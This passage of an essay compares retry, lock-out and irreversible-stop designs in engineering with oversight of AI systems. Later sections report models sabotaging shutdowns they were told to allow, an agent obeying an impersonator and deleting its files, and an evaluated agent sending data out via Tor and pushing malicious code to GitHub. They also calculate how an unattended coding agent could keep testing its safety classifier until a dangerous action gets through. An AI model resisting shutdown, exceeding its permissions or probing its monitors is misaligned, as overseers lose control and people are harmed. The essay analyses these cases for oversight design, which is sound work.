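The American evidence is thin. Since the current rules for pausing individual stocks took effect, the index had fallen by 6% on only five days, and on four of those it went on to fall by 7%. A magnet effect could explain that, but so could an ordinary panic. A difference between the two countries' rules could explain the different results. In China, when trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell at once. After a Level 1 halt in the United States, the market has to fall another thirteen points before it closes for the day. Traders can see a halt coming and act on it, a complication that a payment service's circuit breaker doesn't normally have.

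### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest evidence against automatic recovery comes from two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. The US aviation regulator's account (FAA, 2020) centers on a piece of flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

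The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual conditions, such as an approach to a stall, they made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When a sensor showed that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

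The original version of MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could counter it by pressing a trim switch on the control wheel, which moved the stabilizer back. But this correction also reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor reading was still high. The cycle could repeat for as long as the pilot kept correcting it.

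The crew could also stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer motor. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same kind of trouble, and its crew used the switches and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure, and after the crash it ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure. The second crash came four months after that order. The pilots on both flights that crashed had a way to keep MCAS stopped, but they had to recognize the problem and find the right switches while also attending to several warnings.

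Automatic recovery works badly for a fault like this one because the fault persists, the software can't detect it, and each new attempt adds to the harm. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, so waiting longer would not have corrected its readings. MCAS used the same faulty sensor to determine whether to act again. A failed trial payment leaves the shop no worse off, but each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

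Boeing's redesign of MCAS keeps automatic recovery but restricts it. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above a threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below that threshold. Using the trim switch no longer resets it. If the pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and may then continue, but only up to the limit of that single command.

The software also compares the readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, it disables MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight. It does the same if the stabilizer moves so far from its starting position that the pilots might not be able to control the aircraft with the column alone. The crew can clear the general caution light, but a light marked "SPEED TRIM FAIL" stays on until the end of the flight,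 and the system records the fault for maintenance staff. Losing MCAS is acceptable because the aircraft seldom meets the conditions in which it needs MCAS.

The FAA accepted that MCAS can keep running on one sensor when the other's electrical circuit fails in a way the aircraft can detect, because the computer can identify which signal to ignore. When two apparently valid sensors disagree, the computer cannot tell which one is wrong. MCAS then stays off even if the readings later agree again, because agreement would not show that the faulty sensor had been repaired.

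## The case for a few retries and then a lock-out

When a controller trips, it usually can't tell whether the fault is temporary, which suits automatic recovery, or lasting, which suits a compulsory reset. Many industries find out by letting the system restart itself a fixed number of times. If the fault keeps coming back, the system locks out and waits for a person. Boilers and power lines work this way. Regulators and software companies now apply similar limits to drivers who stop watching the road, chatbot users who keep typing unlawful requests, and coding agents that keep attempting forbidden actions.

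### Lighting a burner

A burner control can only light a flame by opening a fuel valve, so every attempt releases fuel before the control knows whether it will burn. The European standard for these controls is EN 298, published by the standards body CEN. CEN's *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2022), the current edition, defines the steps of a start. On a gas burner with a fan, they typically go like this:

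1. The thermostat calls for heat. The control responds only if it is not already in lock-out.
2. The fan blows air through the combustion chamber and the flue to drive out any leftover fuel. CEN calls this the pre-purge.
3. The control switches on the ignition spark and opens the fuel valve.
4. The safety time begins when the valve opens. It is the longest that the control will let fuel flow without a flame, usually a few seconds.
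5. A flame detector watches the burner. If it signals a flame in time, the burner keeps running and the detector keeps watching. If it doesn't, the control closes the valve.

The response to a failure depends on the control and the cause. *Basic Documentation LME7* (2018), a Siemens manual for one such control, lists a different response for each cause.

| What goes wrong | What the control does |
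|---|---|
| The mains power fails | Restarts when the power returns |
| The flame goes out during operation | Locks out or tries once more, depending on the program module |
| No flame by the end of the safety time | Locks out |
| The detector picks up light during the waiting time before ignition | Blocks the start and locks out after about 30 seconds |

A power cut doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the burner, so a restart is reasonable. Light detected before ignition is more worrying, because either something is burning that shouldn't be or the detector is signalling a flame when there is none. A detector with that fault would also signal a flame after a failed ignition, so a retry wouldn't show whether the burner had lit.

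Other Siemens controls allow up to three repetitions, whether the flame failed to appear or went out later. CEN calls an automatic repetition "recycling" and defines it as a repeat of the full start-up sequence. A burner that purges before it lights therefore purges again on each new attempt. If the last permitted attempt fails, the control locks out.

When the LME7 locks out, it shuts off the fuel valves, the burner motor and the ignition in less than a second, and a red light comes on. The lock-out survives a power cut and lasts until somebody presses a button on the control for about a second. On the controls that allow three repetitions, the count starts again each time the thermostat calls for heat. A burner that fails twice every morning and lights on the third attempt will therefore never lock out, even though it needs repair.

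### Why repeated resets are dangerous

After a boiler locks out, a person in a cold house has a strong motive to keep pressing the reset button. Each press can make the boiler try again and release more fuel.

If a burner releases half a liter of gas per second and has a safety time of four seconds, each failed attempt adds two liters of unburned gas to the combustion chamber. If the chamber holds 100 liters and nothing clears it, three failed attempts bring the mixture to about 6% gas. Natural gas can explode when it makes up about 5% or more of the mixture with air, so a spark on the next attempt could ignite all the gas in the chamber at once. Unburned oil can also build up, as liquid or vapor.

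Purging is supposed to prevent this. CEN defines an "inter-purge time" between an unsuccessful ignition and the next attempt, during which the fan clears the chamber. On burners without fans, a waiting period lets natural ventilation clear it. Both methods work only if air can get through. A blocked flue could both stop the burner from lighting and keep the unburned fuel in the chamber.

The control offers only limited protection against repeated resets. For faults inside the control, CEN requires it to return to lock-out if someone resets it while the fault is still present. Siemens describes the same behavior in the *User Manual LMS14*, where the new lock-out is instant. But a blocked nozzle or a worn spark electrode may be undetectable until the control tries to light the burner. In that case, the only way to check is to try again, which releases more fuel.

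The LMS14 guards against a stuck reset button. It accepts a press of about 0.4 to 10 seconds, and a longer press locks the control until someone resets it again. This would work against a person who taped the button down but not one who pressed it ten times.

CEN notes that the switching of a thermostat can clear a volatile lock-out, just as a power cut can. A non-volatile lock-out prevents somebody from turning the thermostat down and up again to give the burner several more attempts without going near it.

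### Power lines that reconnect themselves

A recloser is a switch on a power line that opens when the current gets too high, waits, and closes again by itself. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when lightning makes an arc between two wires or a branch touches them and falls. Cutting the power lets the arc go out, and the line usually works when the current returns. If a tree is lying across the wires, the fault is still there when the recloser closes, so it opens again.

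A common setting allows three reconnections. The first may come within a second, and later ones after longer waits to give a swaying branch time to settle. If the fault remains after the third, the recloser locks open until the power company closes it, normally after a crew has looked for the damage.

The attempts can differ. Power companies often make the first opening very fast, to cut the power before a fuse on a side branch can melt. If the fault was brief, the whole line recovers and nobody has to replace the fuse. Later openings are slower, which gives the fuse time to melt and disconnect the damaged branch. This restores power to customers on the rest of the line.

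Engineers commonly estimate that 70% to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary. A fault on an underground cable usually means damaged insulation, which does not repair itself, so utilities seldom use automatic reclosing on lines that run entirely underground.

### Why three retries are usually enough

Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of faults are permanent and that each retry clears 80% of the passing faults that remain. These inputs are round numbers, not measurements. After *n* failed retries, the chance that the fault is permanent is

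0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20ⁿ)

The first term is the share of faults that are permanent and make every retry fail. The second is the share that are temporary but have lasted through *n* retries.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% |
| 2 | 86% | 11% |
| 3 | 97% | 2.5% |

Out of 1,000 trips, the first retry would clear 640, the second 128 and the third about 26. A fourth would clear only about five of the remaining 206. The first three retries would therefore save nearly 800 visits by a person, and almost all the faults left after them would need a repair.

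When to stop retrying depends on how the harm from a failed retry compares with the trouble of calling someone out. After three failures, a fourth retry has about one chance in forty of working, so it is worth making only if a failure does less than about a fortieth as much harm as a visit would cause trouble. A web server easily meets that condition, which helps explain why Kubernetes can reasonably restart a crashed program hundreds of times a day. On a burner, each failure may leave fuel behind, so even one or two retries may be too many.

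The result also depends on how well the retries work. If each retry cleared only half of the temporary faults, three failures would leave a 67% chance that the fault was permanent, and it would take seven failures to reach 97%.

### When the calculation fails

The calculation fails when the retries themselves do damage. Reconnecting a power line while a fallen tree is touching it sends a large current through the fault again, which can burn the wire or throw sparks, so some companies turn off reclosing in fire season. The Therac-25's limit on how often the technician could press "proceed" would have been reasonable for harmless glitches, but when the fault was dangerous, each press could deliver another overdose. If a single retry can kill somebody, the system should not retry at all, even when most faults are temporary.

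The calculation also assumes that a passing fault has an independent chance of clearing before each retry. But if a branch rests on a line for a minute before the wind takes it off, a recloser that makes all three attempts in five seconds tests the same branch each time. If 80% of passing faults clear before the first retry and the rest outlast all three, the chance that the fault is permanent is 56% after three failures, the same as after one. Spacing the retries out makes them more informative but lengthens the interruption for customers whose fault would have cleared anyway.

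### Driver assistance that switches off for the rest of the drive

Some cars can steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN body that sets vehicle rules for many countries, requires such a system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. At speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and doesn't look back gets these responses at the latest:

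- After 5 seconds, the system asks the driver to look at the road.
- After 8 seconds, the warning becomes more intense and includes a sound or a vibration.
- After 13 seconds, the system tells the driver to take over the steering at once.
- After 18 seconds, the system treats the driver as unavailable and begins to bring the car to a safe stop.

A car at 120 km/h covers 600 meters in those 18 seconds. For a driver who takes both hands off the wheel, the limit is 25 seconds, or 30 if the system can confirm that the driver is still looking at the road.

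A driver who responds to a warning can carry on. But after no more than two of these automatic stops for prolonged inattention, UNECE requires the manufacturer to prevent the driver from activating the system again until the car is next started. The first stop might be due to a dropped phone, but a second on the same drive suggests that the driver is tired or doesn't intend to watch the road, and another warning is unlikely to change that.

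The driver can clear this volatile lock-out by switching the car off and on, and nobody checks whether the driver is fit to continue. It is therefore not a lock-out in the strict sense, although having to stop the car interrupts the drive and might persuade a tired driver to rest.

The count is also only as accurate as the monitoring. The system can treat a driver as attentive again after they look back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds, if the situation allows. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, because a quick glance at the road every few seconds would otherwise keep the warnings from escalating. It also acknowledges that the monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. In April 2026, WP.29, the UN forum responsible for the regulation, put forward its *Proposal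 for a 02 series of amendments*, which includes enhanced monitoring and warnings.

Tesla has used a longer suspension. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, the car switches off its driver-assistance features for the rest of the drive, and a driver who collects several of these "strikes" loses the features for about a week. Tesla extended such suspensions to its basic Autopilot system in a December 2023 recall of about two million cars in the US. The recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, into crashes in which Autopilot was in use.

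When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged had been too weak for how much Autopilot allowed them to do. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. A week's suspension is harder to escape than one that ends with the drive, but it still ends on a timer, whether or not the driver's behavior has changed.

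### Suspending chatbot users

China applied a similar count to users of chatbots and other generative AI services. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires companies to check what users type in every conversation. A company should suspend service to a user who enters unlawful or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day. The material covers 29 kinds of risk. A user might enter it once by accident, out of curiosity or with intent, but five times in a day is much less likely to be an accident.

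Each limit covers cases the other misses. If only consecutive entries counted, a user could make two unlawful requests, ask about the weather to reset the count, and then make two more. Under the daily limit, this user would be locked out on the fifth unlawful request, but by stopping at four a day, they could still make 1,460 in a year without reaching either limit.

Any count of this kind also includes the filter's mistakes. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on the 2024 document, requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out unlawful content, and to answer all others. A historian who asks several legitimate questions about a forbidden subject may set off the same filter each time. Because these errors are not independent, the fifth error is hardly better evidence of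 bad intent than the first.

### Counting a coding agent's blocked actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. When first released, it asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that developers therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. It announced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, the classifier's default rules block actions such as deploying software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

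When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Users can't change either number. The total carries on through the session and resets only when it reaches twenty. If a separate safety check stops the classifier from reviewing an action, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves both counters unchanged, because the action has not been found dangerous.

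A high total of blocks can reflect a long session. If the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless action in a hundred, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 2,000 reviewed actions. Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance at that rate, but they could easily happen if the classifier didn't know that a particular server belonged to the developer's company. Anthropic usually attributes repeated blocks to the classifier lacking this kind of information about the user's systems. A developer can supply that information, which is a good reason to ask one.

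The current user can end the pause, so it is not a lock-out. Auto mode resumes when the developer approves the action that Claude Code is asking about. The developer may well know best whether the action is safe but, like the worker at the conveyor, also wants the task finished.

Unattended runs may not pause at all. Developers can run Claude Code from a script, with no one at the keyboard and no other way to request approval. When such a run reaches either limit, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a classifier error, but it also lets the agent keep testing the classifier. Limiting attempts lowers the chance that one will succeed, which is why a bank card allows only a few wrong PINs. If the classifier wrongly approved one dangerous action in a hundred, and its errors were independent, an agent that tried a hundred dangerous actions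 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the run ended after three attempts, the chance would be about 3%.

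## The case for suspension that cannot be reversed

If only one person can reset a system, that person becomes a target. Somebody can steal the conveyor supervisor's key, threaten her until she uses it, or persuade her that the belt is safe when it isn't. An irreversible suspension removes these risks because no key exists and nobody can restart the belt.

Irreversible suspension may also discourage people from trying to force a restart. Some shops keep their cash in a safe that the staff cannot open, and put up a sign telling customers so. A robber who believes the sign gains nothing by threatening the cashier. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators can gain strength by visibly giving up their freedom to concede. With an automated system, the pressure is more likely to come from an owner who loses money every hour that it stands still. As long as a reset exists,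 the owner has a reason to keep asking for it. The lack of a reset deters people only if they know about it, just as the safe deters only robbers who know the staff cannot open it.

### When it is worth losing the system

Removing the reset makes sense only if one wrongful restart would do more harm than the whole system is worth. The owner must also have a backup or be able to bear losing the system to a false trigger.

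The first condition is not enough by itself. A wrongful restart of the conveyor could kill somebody, which is far worse than losing a conveyor, but a supervisor who inspects the belt makes that unlikely. If every trip destroyed the controller, a loose guard switch could use up two a day. A backup that restores everything would make the suspension reversible again, because whoever controls the backup could restart the system.

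Permanent suspension also works badly when the reason for the stop is disputed. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez recounts that Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the bypass, and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. If the order had required Anthropic to delete the models, the fix would have been useless.

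### Security modules that erase their keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. Banks use these modules to check card PINs. Many modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, because a thief who opened one could copy the keys and use them elsewhere, perhaps for years before anyone noticed.

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. AMD's white paper *Physical Security* explains that a tamper response should immediately erase all the module's unprotected secrets. At level 4, tamper detection must cover the entire enclosure, and the module must have built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions, which an attacker can use to force errors. The standard covers both accidental and deliberate conditions because a sensor can't distinguish cooling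 by an attacker's freezer spray from cooling in a delivery van.

The IBM 4769, a security module on a plug-in card, reached level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, under the US validation program for such modules (NIST, *Certificate #4079*). IBM warns in its installation manual that if "tampering or accident" sets off any of the sensors, the card erases its protected memory, including the device key it needs to operate, and becomes permanently inoperable. Removing battery power has the same effect, and IBM tells customers to keep the card within its temperature limits.

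Even routine maintenance can destroy such a card. According to IBM's battery instructions for some older models, removing a battery without first connecting a fresh one could make the card useless. One model has four batteries, but each replacement kit contains only two, so the technician needs two kits before starting.

A bank can protect itself against this by running several modules and keeping copies of its own keys, perhaps split among several employees so that no one holds a whole key. It then loses a module and some time instead of access to its data. The copies become the thief's best target, so the bank has to protect them as carefully as the modules.

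Erasure can also destroy evidence. If the erased memory held the record of which sensor fired, the bank may never learn whether somebody attacked the card or a battery failed. Designers can avoid this by sending the log to another machine as events happen, provided the log contains no secrets.

### Phones and SIM cards

An iPhone owner can set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. Ten guesses have a one in 100,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen six-digit code. The phone erases the data by destroying the keys to its encrypted storage, which is much faster than overwriting every photo and message.

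The owner can set up the phone again and restore a backup, so the loss is usually bearable. Without a backup, a child who keeps guessing could erase years of a parent's photographs. Phones reduce this risk by imposing longer and longer waits between wrong guesses.

In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erase function on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters, so that the FBI could try passcodes without risking the data. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after an outside party helped it get into the phone. The dispute supports the case for irreversible suspension, since the court would have had nothing to order Apple to do if the phone had already erased itself. It also illustrates the main objection, because erasure would have destroyed any evidence on the phone.

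A SIM card, which identifies a phone to its network, locks after three wrong PINs. A second, longer code called a PUK unlocks it. If the phone company holds the PUK and checks the caller's identity before giving it out, this is an operator-only reset. Many companies print the PUK on the packaging, where the owner or a thief who has the packaging can read it. After ten wrong PUKs, the card normally becomes permanently unusable. This prevents a thief from guessing PUKs forever, and little is lost because the phone company can issue a new card for the same number.

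### Rockets that can't wait for an inspection

A rocket that veers off course cannot stop in midair while somebody looks for the cause. Large rockets therefore carry a flight-termination system. In many designs, explosive charges tear open the tanks so that the propellant burns up at once and the rocket can't come down intact on a town. Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket is also lost if its flight is terminated, although its system, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), only shuts down the engines.

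A suspension may be harder to order when it cannot be reversed. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course just after liftoff and crashed near a village. O'Callaghan writes in Aerospace America that the Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but according to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer whom O'Callaghan interviewed, China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

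On newer rockets, an onboard computer makes the decision instead of a person. The computer needs milliseconds, while a human officer needs three to five seconds, during which a rocket traveling at two kilometers per second covers six to ten kilometers.

SpaceX's Starship had such a computer on its first full test flight, on April 20, 2023. When the rocket deviated from its expected path, the computer issued a destruct command. FAA (2023) told SpaceX in a letter that the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay". SpaceX reported that all the detonators had fired as expected, yet the rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the system had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and needed a much longer detonating cord. He also thought the denser air lower down had helped break the rocket apart.

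Nobody was hurt, because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico. But a command that nobody can cancel is of little use if the hardware doesn't carry it out, and once all the charges had fired, none were left for a second attempt. Engineers can test the parts separately, but a full test destroys a rocket. SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX's license had covered only one launch, and the FAA required the company to show that it had completed the corrective actions before flying again.

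False triggers happen too. On Electron's first test flight, in May 2017, safety officers terminated a healthy rocket four minutes after liftoff, at an altitude of 224 kilometers. The ground equipment had lost contact with it, and the officers' procedures called for termination. According to Rocket Lab's account in SpaceNews, a contractor had not switched on error correction in a device that turned radio signals into position data. Roberts (2018), in *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*, confirms from the safety team's side that the rocket was on a safe path.

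Rocket Lab could diagnose the mistake because the evidence was on the ground. It had more than 25,000 channels of flight data, and its own receivers hadn't lost the signal. When engineers replayed the raw radio recordings through correctly configured equipment, the problem disappeared. The company could also tolerate the loss because the flight was an uncrewed test. The company's next rocket reached orbit in January 2018 with three satellites.

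An onboard system would probably have avoided this false trigger, since it doesn't depend on a ground link. NASA describes its own version as independent and self-contained. But letting an off-course rocket continue can endanger people on the ground. Four days after Electron's success, an Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction and passed over the nearby town of Kourou in French Guiana. Terminating that flight would have lost its two satellites, which still reached orbit, though at a lower altitude than planned.

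### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown

MakerDAO was a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. Users locked up cryptocurrency as collateral in "vaults" and borrowed Dai, a token meant to be worth one US dollar. Holders of another token, MKR, voted on changes to the system.

MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* describes two ways to trigger the shutdown. MKR holders could approve it in a vote, or they could deposit 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply, into a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module, which immediately destroyed the tokens. At $1,000 per MKR, triggering the shutdown this way would have cost holders $50 million, which gave them a strong reason not to do it lightly.

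The deposit route existed because attackers might control the vote. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* says the module has two purposes, to counter malicious governance and to prevent somebody from exploiting a critical bug. If attackers bought enough MKR to win votes, they could vote to take the collateral, and they would also control any reset that depended on a vote. Honest holders in the minority therefore needed a shutdown that the majority could not reverse.

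Once triggered, the shutdown froze new borrowing and voting, and fixed the price of each kind of collateral. Vault owners could immediately withdraw whatever collateral they had beyond their debt. Holders of Dai had to wait and then exchange their tokens for a share of the rest. Suppose the system had only two vaults:

| | Collateral | Dai borrowed | Owner can withdraw | Left for Dai holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
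| First vault | $150 | 100 | $50 | $100 |
| Second vault | $80 | 100 | Nothing | $80 |

The holders of the 200 Dai would share $180 of collateral, or 90 cents for each Dai. They would get the same proportion whenever they claimed, so nobody would have a reason to rush. But they would receive cryptocurrency in amounts based on the fixed prices, and its market value could keep falling while they waited.

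MakerDAO put vault owners first to encourage them to keep plenty of collateral in place even when a shutdown seemed likely. In normal operation, MKR holders covered shortfalls, but MKR might be worthless after a shutdown, so the loss fell on Dai holders instead. The strongest objection to the design is that people who had borrowed nothing and had no vote could lose money because of a false trigger. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a research note on the design, examines how large the deposit should be. A low threshold lets a small group close a healthy system, while a high one may leave honest holders unable to act in time.

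Losing evidence was less of a concern because the transactions remained on a public blockchain. MKR holders could also launch a replacement with a new Dai token, so users might have had another system to move to.

Nobody could reverse a shutdown, but voters could disable the module beforehand, a weakness one would expect from the argument from commitment. Sky warns that if a group deposited too little MKR, other voters would probably notice and disable the module before the total reached the threshold. The group would then lose its tokens without causing a shutdown.

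MakerDAO is now called Sky, and SKY has replaced MKR as its voting token. As part of that change, Sky (2025) asked voters in May 2025 to disable the module by making the amount of MKR required to trigger it infinite. Its documentation now marks the module as deprecated. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit*, which reviewed the changeover software, notes that the module is disabled but excludes the economic consequences from its scope. The 2025 proposal also added Protego, a tool that lets voters cancel an approved change during the 48-hour delay before it takes effect. Protego can block one bad change without shutting down the whole system, but it works through the same voting system that the module was meant to check.

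### AI chips that stop without a license

An operating license stops a system unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, whereas the other designs keep a system running until something triggers the stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes such licenses for the chips in AI data centers. A security module on the chip would block it from operating without an up-to-date license from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licenses would first be used to enforce export controls on smuggled chips. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) reports a broader possibility, in which a regulator cuts off access to AI training by refusing to renew a license.

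Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, develops the idea in detail. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building, so he makes stopping the default. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A renewal works like this:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the license issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
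2. The issuer uses a private key to sign a license for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old license. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new nonce matches one of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁵. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a large AI chip. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

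After a license lapses, the issuer can sign a new one, and the chip will work as it did before. The owner cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, and opening the chip doesn't help because it stores only the public key. If the security holds, only the issuer can restart the chip. The issuer can therefore correct a mistaken stop, but threatening the owner won't get the chip running again.

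Switching the power off and on clears a volatile latch but not Petrie's stop, because the chip's allowance starts at zero every time the power comes on. A thief who unplugs the chip to carry it away therefore loses any unused allowance, but after a power cut at a data center, every chip needs new licenses before it can work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier, firmware-based version in which the chip checks non-volatile memory for unused licenses when it starts. If it had licenses left, that chip could restart without contacting anyone, even if it had been stolen.

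False triggers are the main objection here too. Even without a faulty sensor, a broken network connection or a bankrupt license issuer could stop thousands of chips that nobody has misused. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite link or hand-carried storage devices. Longer licenses make accidental stops rarer but let a misused chip run longer before it stops. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a milder option, in which a chip with an expired license runs at reduced capacity.

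Most of the evidence should survive, because logs and AI models stored on other equipment remain after the chips stop. Somebody still has to keep them, and Perez found no AI governance instrument that fully specifies what people must preserve after a stop.

The stop is less certain to hold against a determined attacker. CNAS warned that commercial versions of the technology usually aren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the technology. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS plan as a proposal and repeated the warning that existing systems need hardening.

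The private key is the other weak point. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and giving different batches of chips different keys. He also recommends storing the keys in hardware security modules, but these may erase the keys after a false alarm. If every copy of a key were lost, the chips that depended on it would stop for good, so he calls for encrypted backups in several places. An issuer that wanted to retire the chips permanently could destroy every copy, but it could not easily prove that none was left.

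## Suspending AI agents and chatbots from outside the session

Petrie's chip licenses would stop an AI system without telling the model anything. The user of an AI agent can try the simpler method of typing "stop", but engineers don't rely on this because of how an agent is built. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program, which gives the model its task and carries out the model's requests, such as sending an email or searching a database. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only produces a request. The email is sent only when the program, which has access to the email account, acts on that request.

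A typed "stop" reaches the model as more text, alongside the original task, the results of earlier steps and whatever the agent has read on the web. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to, and in some experiments models sabotaged a shutdown they had been told to allow. Agents can also obey too readily. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him.

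### Putting the stop in the program

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to pay invoices. The current user is a clerk who gives the agent its tasks, and the operator is the finance manager. The wholesaler could build the stop into the program as a switch that only the manager can change. While the switch is off, the program discards every request the model makes, so no payment orders reach the bank even if the model keeps producing them.

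The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility as its eighth principle for managing agents. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build shutdown mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop". Singapore's technology regulator similarly recommends that kill switches for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, run on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter.

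The principle covers stopping an agent in much more detail than who may restart it. If the clerk could turn the wholesaler's switch back on, the stop would be outside the model, but someone in the session could still override it. Bengio and colleagues also limit their advice to agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised. They leave open the problem of an agent that works as built but pursues the wrong goal.

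The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organizations should run agents in a sandbox that restricts what they can communicate with, and should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also wants firms to work out how much autonomy an agent needs and what could go wrong before they deploy it. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice. In a separate statement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting an incident afterward would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

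The NCSC also wants organizations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is whose. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could suspend them, and OpenAI could hardly do that before it knew they were responsible.

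AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had to suspend an agent during one of its own evaluations. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access, none of which required the agent's cooperation. But the proposed change was already on GitHub, and stopping the evaluations could not remove it.

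### Six places to halt a running agent

The wholesaler's agent could leave something similar behind. At 10 a.m. the clerk asks it to pay the day's invoices. One is fake, and the agent orders the bank to pay a fraudster $40,000. The bank will release the money at 4 p.m. The agent has scheduled another payment for the next morning and started a sub-agent, a second agent that works for the first, to email suppliers. At 10:05 a.m. the manager notices the fake invoice.

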